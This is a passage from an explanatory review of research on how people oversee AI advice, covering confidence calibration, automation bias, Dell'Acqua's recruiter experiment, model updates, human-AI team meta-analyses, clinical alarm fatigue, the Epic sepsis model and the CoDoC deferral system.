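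People had much more trouble with the reversed scale, on which lower confidence meant a better answer. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of them still got no more than 60% of their judgements right, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. These people had mostly learned to ignore the confidence rather than to read it backwards. A language model whose confidence is consistently reversed would be unusual, so this matters less in practice than people's success in correcting for the other two scales.

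The set-up strongly favoured learning. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that the best possible player would have judged 97% of the answers correctly. That corresponds to an AUROC of more than 0.99, whereas the language models Kim and Kang tested averaged 0.70 for stated confidence. If the dots game had used an AUROC of 0.70, the best possible player would have judged only about 64% of the answers correctly. People would also have learned less from each outcome, because right and wrong answers would often have come with the same confidence.

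The amount of feedback may explain why these people learned while those in the second city experiment didn't. People in the city experiment got feedback on only ten practice photos, and an AI that is right 70% of the time makes about three mistakes in ten. People in the dots game saw about 25 mistakes. They also made no predictions of their own, as Li and Steyvers point out, so they had no first answer to return to if they distrusted the AI in general. Li and Steyvers add that learning would probably be harder with late or missing feedback.

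Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can learn to correct an AI's confidence, designers could tolerate more miscalibration and concentrate on helping people work with the AI. This favours the stronger model for overseers who quickly find out whether many of the model's answers were right. A weaker but calibrated model helps more when the overseer is new to the system or seldom finds out what was right. Overseers may also have to relearn this correction after an update that changes how the model states its confidence.

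### When people make little use of the number

Calibration can't help an overseer who ignores a model's stated confidence, and several experiments suggest that people often do. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people without medical training to judge 15 pictures of skin lesions, three of which showed cancer. People were right 53% of the time at first and 67% after seeing advice from an AI that was right on 12 of the 15. One group saw no confidence, another saw the AI's raw confidence, which averaged 88%, and a third saw a calibrated percentage, which averaged 80%.

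When people disagreed with the AI, neither percentage affected how likely they were to switch to its answer. Higher confidence made switching more likely only in a fourth group, which saw the calibrated figure as a frequency. For example, the screen might show that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar cases benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

Even the frequencies didn't reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and people had initially been right, those who saw frequencies switched to the wrong answer in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 for those who saw no confidence. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only about a dozen people in each group, Cao and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect. Any such display is also limited by how confident the AI can be when it is wrong. In one picture, 86% of people recognised a cancer on their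 own, but the AI called it benign with a raw confidence of 94%.

People may respond weakly to percentages because a high probability feels lower than it is. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried to correct for this with a formula from prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks:

Perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

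An earlier estimate put γ at 0.71 for Americans. At that value, a stated 90% feels like 79%, and 10% feels like 17%. The researchers therefore moved the calibrated probabilities closer to 0% and 100% so that people would perceive them accurately. They tested this on forecasts of rain and of whether borrowers would repay a loan. For the rain forecasts, people said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity.

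Calibration reduced the expected calibration error of the rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008, but it wasn't enough to make people's decisions follow the forecasts closely. In both tasks, people's decisions correlated most strongly with the stretched version of the calibrated forecasts, though people reported about the same trust in every version. Like the exaggerated advice, the stretched figures made people respond more strongly. But a decision that follows a forecast more closely isn't always a better one, so Nizri and colleagues' results support exaggerating only indirectly.

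Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, that showing probabilities made little difference. They chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. On visual puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for every option got 60.5% right, not significantly more than people who saw only its answer. On logical reasoning questions from the law school admission test, people who saw the probabilities got 47.0% right, those who saw only the answer got 48.5%, and those who saw a written explanation from the language model got 72.5%.

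The probabilities did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues tested a rule on the puzzle data that accepted the AI's answer if its top option was far enough ahead of the next one in probability, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have got 69.5% right, 9 points more than the people who saw the same probabilities. The exact gain is uncertain because the rule was applied after the experiment and the group had only 20 people. The result still suggests that some of the benefit of good confidence estimates may be easier to get by having software decide which cases a person should answer than by showing people the numbers.

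Experienced users can have good reasons to ignore confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 skilled quiz players who competed in teams with two AI systems each. On team questions, the players agreed on an answer, saw both systems' answers, confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. An observer watching recordings noted the reasons the teams gave when revising their answers. Agreement between the AIs accounted for 54.8% of decisions and the players' own knowledge for 35.0%. Confidence accounted for only 2.2%, and decisions based on it were right 52.3% of the time.

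The systems came from different builders and expressed confidence differently, so 90% from one was not comparable to 90% from another. When one question began by describing a man in a multi-coloured top hat, an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and after that the players barred that AI from answering on its own. Teams got better at choosing the right AI when the two disagreed, going from 27% of the time to 75% over the tournament. They learned this from the systems' records and explanations, and the stated percentages helped little.

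The players' main alternative to relying on confidence often misled them when their first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same wrong answer. In those cases, they rejected the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues observed a competition and didn't assign confidence levels at random, so they can't tell how the players would have treated a system that was right 90% of the time when it stated 90% confidence.

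### People's confidence in themselves

Whether to accept an AI's answer also depends on how sure people are of their own. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies in which people guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first, 94 people had help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 cases, and about half of them also saw its calibrated confidence. Those who saw it relied less on the AI's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones, and they were no more accurate than the others.

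In the second study, 241 people worked without an AI, and the researchers tried three ways of calibrating their self-confidence. One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong. Another could bet coins on each answer, and a third did a practice session with feedback on how their confidence compared with their results. The explanations and the feedback left people better calibrated than a control group, but betting didn't. People found the explanations mentally demanding, so the researchers chose feedback for the last study.

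In that study, 117 people used an AI that stated its confidence, and about half of them did the feedback session first. The trained group more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was the AI's or their own. They rejected fewer of the AI's right answers, and their final answers were more accurate than the untrained group's, but they were no better at resisting wrong answers from the AI. Some of the gain probably came from practice, since their answers were already better before they saw the AI's. Their first answers were right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI.

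How well it works to side with the more confident party depends on how closely the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. The trained group made fewer mistakes than the untrained group when the AI was confident and right or doubtful and wrong, but more when it was doubtful and right or confident and wrong. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend checking the AI's calibration before training people this way. Overseers who have learned to weigh confidence sensibly benefit more than others from a well-calibrated model, but they are also misled more by a model that is often confidently wrong.

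*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews a 2025 experiment by Li's group in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback reduced it without removing it. In another experiment in the review, with 249 people, those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject advice they should have taken.

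Calibrating an AI separately at each level of a doctor's confidence is harder if the AI influences that confidence. Even when doctors state their confidence before seeing the AI's figure, it may reflect the confidence the AI stated on earlier patients. A table of cases from before the AI was introduced could then give the wrong correction, because doctors who say "high confidence" now may be right less often than doctors who said it then.

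## Experiments that change an AI's accuracy, and automation bias

A weaker model could help its overseers by erring often enough to keep them alert, whatever confidence it states. People may stop checking a model that is nearly always right and then miss the mistakes it does make. This effect favours the weaker model only if the loss of attention lets through more errors than the stronger model's extra accuracy removes.

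### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before language models existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without considering how people will perform afterwards, and leave the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do.

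*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping problems of attention. People become complacent when they have several tasks at once and the others draw attention away from the automated one. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, such as following wrong advice. Even experts are prone to complacency, which simple practice doesn't cure, and to automation bias, which neither training nor instructions prevent.

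Checking less can also be a reasonable response to a model that is rarely wrong. Suppose an overseer picks answers at random, takes 3 minutes to check each one, and always notices when one is wrong.

| Model's accuracy | Errors caught per hour | Time per error caught | Chance that an hour of checking finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 15 minutes | 1% |
| 95% | 1 | 1 hour | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 5 hours | 82% |

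With the 99% model, checking is worthwhile only if missing an error would do more harm than losing five hours of the overseer's time. An overseer with other work to do may be right to stop checking. This becomes automation bias when they accept the model's answer despite signs that it is wrong, though an overseer who has stopped checking won't see those signs.

A much more accurate model may still give better results even if its overseer pays no attention. An overseer who catches three quarters of the 80% model's errors leaves 5 wrong answers in every 100. The 95% model also leaves 5 with no checking, and the 99% model leaves 1. Attention matters more when the accuracy gap is small. An overseer who catches more than 40% of a 75% model's errors, without spoiling any right answers, ends with fewer errors than one who accepts everything from an 85% model.

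In these figures, all errors count as equally harmful. According to slides published by NASA, more automation brings larger benefits when it works and larger problems when it fails, because people who have lost track of the situation respond poorly. A pilot who suddenly has to take over is in a worse position than one who was flying all along. But when an overseer reviews separate answers, missing one error doesn't usually make the next one harder to handle.

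### How better advice can lead to worse decisions

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives a mathematical model of the problem. A recruiter deciding whether a candidate is good enough can either follow an AI's advice or make an effort that always reveals the right answer. A right decision is worth 1 and making the effort subtracts C, so the effort is worthwhile only if the AI's advice has less than a 1 − C chance of being right. A more precise AI puts more cases above that threshold.

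The table shows an invented example with 100 cases and an effort cost of 0.2, which puts the threshold at 80%. Each of the two imperfect AIs is more reliable on one half of the cases than on the other.

| AI's chance of being right | What the recruiter does | Right decisions | Right decisions minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every case | Makes the effort on all | 100 | 80 |
| 85% and 65% | Accepts half | 92.5 | 82.5 |
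| 88% and 82% | Accepts all | 85 | 85 |
| 100% on every case | Accepts all | 100 | 100 |

Improving the AI from useless to good reduces the number of right decisions from 100 to 85. Dell'Acqua proves that a U-shape is general in his model. As the AI improves, decisions first get worse and then get better, and they are perfect only when the AI is useless or perfect.

The recruiter, however, is better off with every improvement in the AI, because the effort saved matters more to them than the mistakes. An employer who cares about right decisions and doesn't make the effort is worse off. Such an employer could fix this without making the AI worse, by doubling the reward for a right decision. Effort would then matter half as much relative to the reward, the threshold would rise to 90%, and the recruiter would make the effort on every case with either imperfect AI. Dell'Acqua also suggests stronger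 incentives as a remedy.

For simplicity, Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort always leads to the right answer. He says the tension remains if effort only improves accuracy. But the person must be better than the AI at the cases they take over, and in his experiment people generally weren't.

### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, averaging about $40 an hour, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a right answer.

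He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. Everyone did 4 applications without help, then 8 with whatever help their group had, and learned the right answer after each. The results come from the last 32 applications, which had no feedback. They exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

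| Group | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| 75% AI | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| 85% AI | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

(The figures for the AI groups combine the average without AI with the published differences, which are adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics.)

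The experiment provides only thin evidence for its best-known finding, that people do worse with a better AI. Recruiters made the right decision almost equally often with the two imperfect AIs, and the difference of one percentage point could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The weaker AI's advantage was clearer on the confidence-weighted score, which also counts how sure recruiters were of each decision, but it was still borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

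Like the expected-utility measure, this score rewards exaggerated confidence, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. A decision made with the highest confidence scores 10 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, while one made with the lowest confidence scores 6 if right and 5 if wrong. Someone who is right 75% of the time would therefore average 7.75 by always stating the highest confidence and 5.75 by always stating the lowest. A recruiter who copied the 85% AI and always claimed to be extremely confident would have scored 8.65. The gap of 0.21 between the groups could therefore reflect higher stated confidence instead of better judgement.

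The difference in effort is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, but they opened hardly more information (8.7 clicks against 8.2, not a significant difference). Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the better AI didn't make people less attentive than they were on their own. The weaker AI made people deliberate for longer than they did alone, but this effect shrank within the hour, from 12 extra seconds per application in the first half of the scored task to 8 in the second.

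#### Too little checking, or too much?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters with the better AI would have done best by always following its advice. The advice was right 85% of the time, but only 74% of their decisions were right. On this reading, their problem was overriding the AI too often.

The published averages support him. In a yes-or-no decision, going against the AI is right only when the AI is wrong. The recruiters went against the 85% AI on about 26 applications in 100, and for accuracy to fall by 11 points, roughly 8 of those decisions must have been right and 18 wrong. The other group went against the 75% AI on 47 in 100 and was right about half the time, so their corrections and their mistakes cancelled out. (This would mean that they caught nearly all of the weaker AI's errors, which seems too good for people who are right 72% of the time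 alone, so these figures are rough.)

Dell'Acqua reads the same results differently. He used the random assignment to estimate the effect of following the AI more often, and found that it lowered performance among recruiters with an imperfect AI. But the estimated effect on right decisions was close to zero and very uncertain, and the effect on the confidence-weighted score was only marginally significant. He also found that the weaker AI's advantage came mainly from experienced recruiters. Their share of right decisions rose by 3.1 percentage points with the 75% AI and 1.0 with the 85% AI, while less experienced recruiters gained 0.4 and 2.5 points. With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters gained less than the others because they overruled it more often. Most of these differences between small groups are too uncertain to rely on, but they fit the idea that a weaker AI helps only people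 who have something to add to its advice.

#### The description of the AI

It is also unclear whether the recruiters responded to the AI's accuracy or to its description. In eight practice applications, an 85% AI makes about one mistake and a 75% AI about two, so most recruiters could hardly have noticed the difference themselves. Collins notes that the instructions differed in more than the percentage. They said the better AI had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had been performing "well" and made "some". He suspects the wording mattered more than the numbers, and expects the difference in recruiters' accuracy wouldn't replicate, though he is more optimistic about time and effort. He proposes repeating the experiment with the descriptions mixed. If a more modest description were enough to keep people alert, an employer could describe the better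 AI that way without losing any of its accuracy. In 2026 Dell'Acqua's institute, the HBS AI Institute, still counted the experiment among its foundational research.

Telling people that an AI is accurate doesn't guarantee that they will follow it. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues told 27 people that an AI had been right about 76% of the time on visual puzzles. They got 37.0% right alone and only 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. An explanation of each answer then made them more confident but no more accurate. Each extra point of confidence in their own initial answer, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds that they would switch by about 42%.

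### When an update brings new errors

A more accurate model can also do harm by making mistakes where its overseer doesn't expect them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that an update can raise a model's accuracy and still lower the human-AI team's performance.

Suppose a model reads 80 of 100 forms correctly, and its overseer has learned that all 20 errors are on handwritten forms. The overseer handles those forms personally and makes no mistakes, so all 100 results are right. An updated model then reads 90 correctly, including every handwritten form, but misreads 10 typed forms that the old model got right. If the overseer keeps handling the handwritten forms and accepting the typed ones, only 90 results are right. If the updated model's 10 errors had all been on handwritten forms, all 100 results would still have been right.

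Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI over many rounds and learned when to trust it. After round 75, the researchers updated the AI so that what people had learned no longer applied, and the team's performance fell.

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible if it fits users' earlier experience. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that standard training didn't produce compatible updates, so they added a penalty for new errors. Developers can adjust the penalty to trade accuracy against compatibility. Microsoft reports that compatibility could be increased somewhat without a significant loss of accuracy, and recommends explaining the update to users when the loss would be too great.

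This is an argument for predictable errors, and an old model's errors are predictable only because people have had time to learn them. The harm should also be temporary if overseers find out which answers were wrong. In the example with forms, an overseer who learns the new pattern needs to handle only 10 forms instead of 20. The overseer wouldn't even need to remember where the errors were if the updated model gave low confidence to the typed forms it misread and the update hadn't changed what its confidence meant.

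### Comparing the team with its better half

Few experiments vary only an AI's accuracy, but many compare people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of results.

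| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with an AI than without one, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The results did not differ significantly between experiments that showed people the AI's confidence and those that did not. Results varied a great deal between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

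Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera's group that illustrates the pattern. In it, the AI was equally accurate on two tasks, and people were much better at one of them.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the hotel review task, people's changes did more harm than good, as did those of the recruiters who used the 85%-accurate AI.

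The −0.54 shows that people working with an AI did worse than the AI would have done alone, not that a stronger AI makes the final decision worse. Compared with people working alone, the teams gained more when the AI was the stronger party (+0.74) than when it was the weaker one (+0.46). On the hotel reviews, people with AI help were 4 percentage points less accurate than the AI but 14 points more accurate than they were unaided. An overseer who has to make the final decision should care about which model leads to better decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that it is often the stronger one, though they compare different tasks, and people who do badly alone also have more room to improve.

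The averages may also understate what overseers can do once they know a system. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, and only 10 of the papers included feedback on which answers were right.

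With feedback, the teams did slightly better than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17). The evidence for this difference was weak, but it was stronger in experiments where the AI explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it). Explanations may help mainly when people can find out which ones to believe. None of the experiments randomly varied the feedback, so other differences between them could explain these results. In three experiments with more detailed data, people gradually moved towards a better-performing AI only if they had informative signals to learn from. This fits the results of the coloured-dots game, and suggests that people often fail to benefit from a stronger AI because they haven't had the chance to learn how good it is.

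### Whether frequent errors make people better at catching them

A weak AI did not keep people alert enough to catch most of its mistakes in experiments by Cohen and colleagues, even with the most helpful explanations. The AIs were wrong 4 times in 10 on visual puzzles and law school questions, which is often enough for people to notice. On the puzzles, people replaced a wrong answer with the right one between 16% and 38% of the time, depending on what else they saw. On the law school questions, the range was 28% to 48%.

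Lack of attention can't be the whole explanation, because the puzzles were hard. People working alone got only 24.6% of them right, so they usually couldn't have given the right answer even if they had distrusted the AI. With its help they did, at best, about as well as if they had accepted all its answers. A more accurate AI would probably have helped them much more than extra vigilance. The experiment didn't test a more accurate AI, so it can't show how much attention people would have paid to one.

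*Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a review of medical uses, reports that clinicians with AI often do better than either alone. That is compatible with Vaccaro and colleagues' findings if the doctors were better than the AI. The result supports giving doctors an AI, but it gives no reason to choose a less accurate one, even though doctors are skilled and often know things about a patient that the AI doesn't.

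Doctors and an AI can also combine their judgements without anyone having to monitor the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups of people and AI systems together were more accurate than either people or AI systems alone, because the people and the AI systems made different kinds of errors. This works best if the doctors reach their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, so that they can't become complacent about it, but that takes time that an overseer might have hoped to save.

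### Two reasons to check less

People may check a better AI less because they have become careless, or because there are fewer errors to find. Recruiters spent less than two thirds as much time with the 85% AI as with the 75% AI, but that difference doesn't show which explanation is right. Their final decisions were about equally good with both AIs, which gives little support to the idea that carelessness outweighed the gain in accuracy. An employer who upgraded from the 75% AI to the 85% AI and kept the same recruiters in charge would have saved time but seen no improvement in the decisions.

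The case for a weaker model is better when the overseer is more accurate than either model and has good reasons for overruling it. Suppose one model is 75% accurate and another is 85% accurate, and the overseer catches half of the weaker model's errors but only 10% of the stronger one's, and never overrules a correct answer. Then 87.5% of decisions are right with the weaker model and 86.5% with the stronger one. If the overseer caught 20% of the stronger model's errors, that model would lead to 88% right decisions and be the better choice. So even in these favourable conditions, the weaker model is better only if the overseer becomes far less attentive to errors as the model's accuracy rises.

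Dell'Acqua proposes designing AI to keep people engaged, rather than just making it worse. A model whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones could help keep them engaged. Suppose a 95% accurate model makes 5 errors in 100 answers, and on average half of those errors are among the 10 answers it is least sure of. An overseer who checks those 10 will find an error in one of every four checks on average, as often as if they checked a 75% accurate model's answers at random. This gives the overseer a reason to stay alert without using a weaker model.

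The other 90 answers still contain 2.5 errors on average, so the overseer also needs calibrated confidence to judge whether they are safe to leave unchecked.

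## Alarms, triage and warnings in working systems

Hospitals already use systems that flag a few doubtful cases for staff. Leaving a patient unflagged is in effect a prediction that nothing is wrong. If the system's confidence in that prediction is too low, it calls staff to patients who don't need them, and if it is too high, staff miss patients who are ill.

### Why most alarms for a rare event are false

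Signal detection theory sorts an alarm system's results into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, where nothing is wrong and no alarm sounds. Lowering the threshold for an alarm turns some misses into hits and some correct rejections into false alarms. Only better discrimination can reduce misses and false alarms at once.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients (1%) have a dangerous illness. Healthy and ill patients' risk scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. With the threshold t standard deviations above the healthy average:

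Share of ill patients flagged = Φ(2 − t)

Share of healthy patients flagged = Φ(−t)

| Ill patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Alarms that are true | Unflagged patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 3,577 of 9,900 | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 80 of 100 | 1,222 of 9,900 | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| 50 of 100 | 225 of 9,900 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 20 of 100 | 22 of 9,900 | 47% | 0.8% |

Most alarms are false at every setting because there are 99 healthy patients for each ill one. When the system raises no alarm, the patient is healthy more than 99% of the time, even if the system misses 80 of the 100 cases, so that figure is a poor measure of how good the system is. Better discrimination greatly reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. If the average scores of ill and healthy patients are three standard deviations apart, a system that catches 80 cases also flags 153 healthy patients, so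 two thirds of its alarms are false.

A well-calibrated system can be working as it should even when most of its alarms are false. If missing an ill patient is 50 times as bad as checking a healthy one, staff should check anyone whose risk is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. With calibrated risks, that threshold flags about 74 ill patients and 890 healthy ones, so about 12 of every 13 alarms are false.

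Now suppose the system doubles its estimate of every patient's odds of illness, which makes it underconfident that healthy patients are healthy. At the same 2% threshold, it flags about 84 ill patients and 1,580 healthy ones. Each extra case it finds comes with about 70 extra false alarms, more than the 50 that staff considered worthwhile.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

People respond to a system's silences as well as its alarms. Psychologists use "compliance" for acting on a warning and "reliance" for carrying on with other work when there is no warning. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one in "over-reliance". In principle, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are right, and reliance only on how often silence is right.

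Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a button if its value left a safe range. The gauge failed in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no warning system and another had a perfect one. A third group's system gave 32 false alarms but never missed a failure, and a fourth group's missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms.

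Misses reduced reliance but not compliance. After a true alarm, people with the miss-prone system reacted in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect system (0.41 seconds). People with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds, probably because they checked the gauge first. They were also worse at detecting failures than people with no warning system.

False alarms also made people rely less on the system. The group that got false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded, because their system never missed a failure. But even when the alarm was silent, they did worse on the joystick task than people with the perfect system, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone.

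Each group had only about eight people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Failures were also far more common than most medical emergencies. The system prone to false alarms was right in 40 of its 72 alarms (56%), a much higher share than hospital alarms usually achieve.

### Drug alerts that doctors override

Prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions, allergies and unsafe doses, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. At a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, they overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts in 2020 (6,551 of 7,098), as Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) report in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* found that doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, and cites earlier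 override rates from 40% to more than 80%.

A doctor who overrides a warning may still act on it. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for an override were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If those doctors did what they said, about 60% of the overridden alerts may have had some effect. But some doctors may have picked a reason just to close the window.

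The override rate alone can't show whether overriding does harm. If 8% of alerts are serious, a 92% override rate could come from doctors who respond to every serious alert and dismiss the rest, or from doctors who dismiss alerts at random and miss 92% of the serious ones. For this reason, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on whether overrides were appropriate as well as how common they were.

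*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that after repeated false alarms, doctors can start overriding alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter. It also cites evidence linking decision-support systems to as much as an 81% reduction in medication errors among hospital inpatients. Turning off the alerts altogether could therefore do more harm than the false alarms.

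### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, which makes health records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). It flagged 18% of the patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Its AUROC was 0.63.

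About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Not being flagged was little reassurance, since 5.4% of unflagged patients had sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients. Doctors already knew about many of the cases the model caught. Only 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late.

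Epic's own evaluation had been more favourable. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes. The Michigan team considered that definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

#### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied it in 227,091 patient visits to four US health systems. For each system, they found the score cutoff that would identify 60% of sepsis cases.

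| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% | AUROC | Flagged patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But the same score means different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best discrimination, but a smaller share of its alarms were true than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

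These results also leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of the total.

Staff also see more alarms than the count of flagged patients suggests, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alarms for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

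*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. The study used the general version of the model, without local adjustment, and Epic's recommended starting threshold of 25. Counting by patient gave 6 false alarms for each true one and an AUROC of 0.86, while counting by prediction gave 24 false alarms for each true one and an AUROC of 0.62.

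Muting further alarms for eight hours after each one lowered the AUROC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, which silences the alarms that would have come closer to the onset.

#### What these comparisons can't separate

Hospital records can't isolate the effect of calibration. When a hospital replaces the first Epic model with the second, it changes both the model's accuracy and the meaning of its scores, and may also change the threshold or the procedure for responding. If patients then do better, any of these changes could be the reason. A hospital could test calibration by using the same model on every ward and randomly varying only the threshold or the way risk is displayed.

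An alarm can also affect the outcome that researchers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm may prompt those orders. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, so any such effect on their results was probably small. The Boston model couldn't have affected doctors' orders, because doctors never saw its scores. Neither study was designed to find out whether the alarms saved lives.

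### Deferral in medical imaging

#### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed by Google researchers and others that decides whether to use an AI's reading of a medical image or leave the case to doctors. This is a form of learning to defer. CoDoC learns from past cases that include the AI's confidence score, the doctors' opinion and the true diagnosis. The AI's score doesn't have to be calibrated, because CoDoC estimates from local records how often the AI and the doctors are right at each score.

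Datasets often contain few past cases of a disease, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. In one US dataset, it had only 26 cancers to learn from and still did better than a simple search for the best thresholds. With plenty of data, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

In British breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. On past mammograms from 25,856 women, CoDoC would have found as many cancers with 25% fewer false positives, and would have cut human readings per examination from 2.1 to 0.7.

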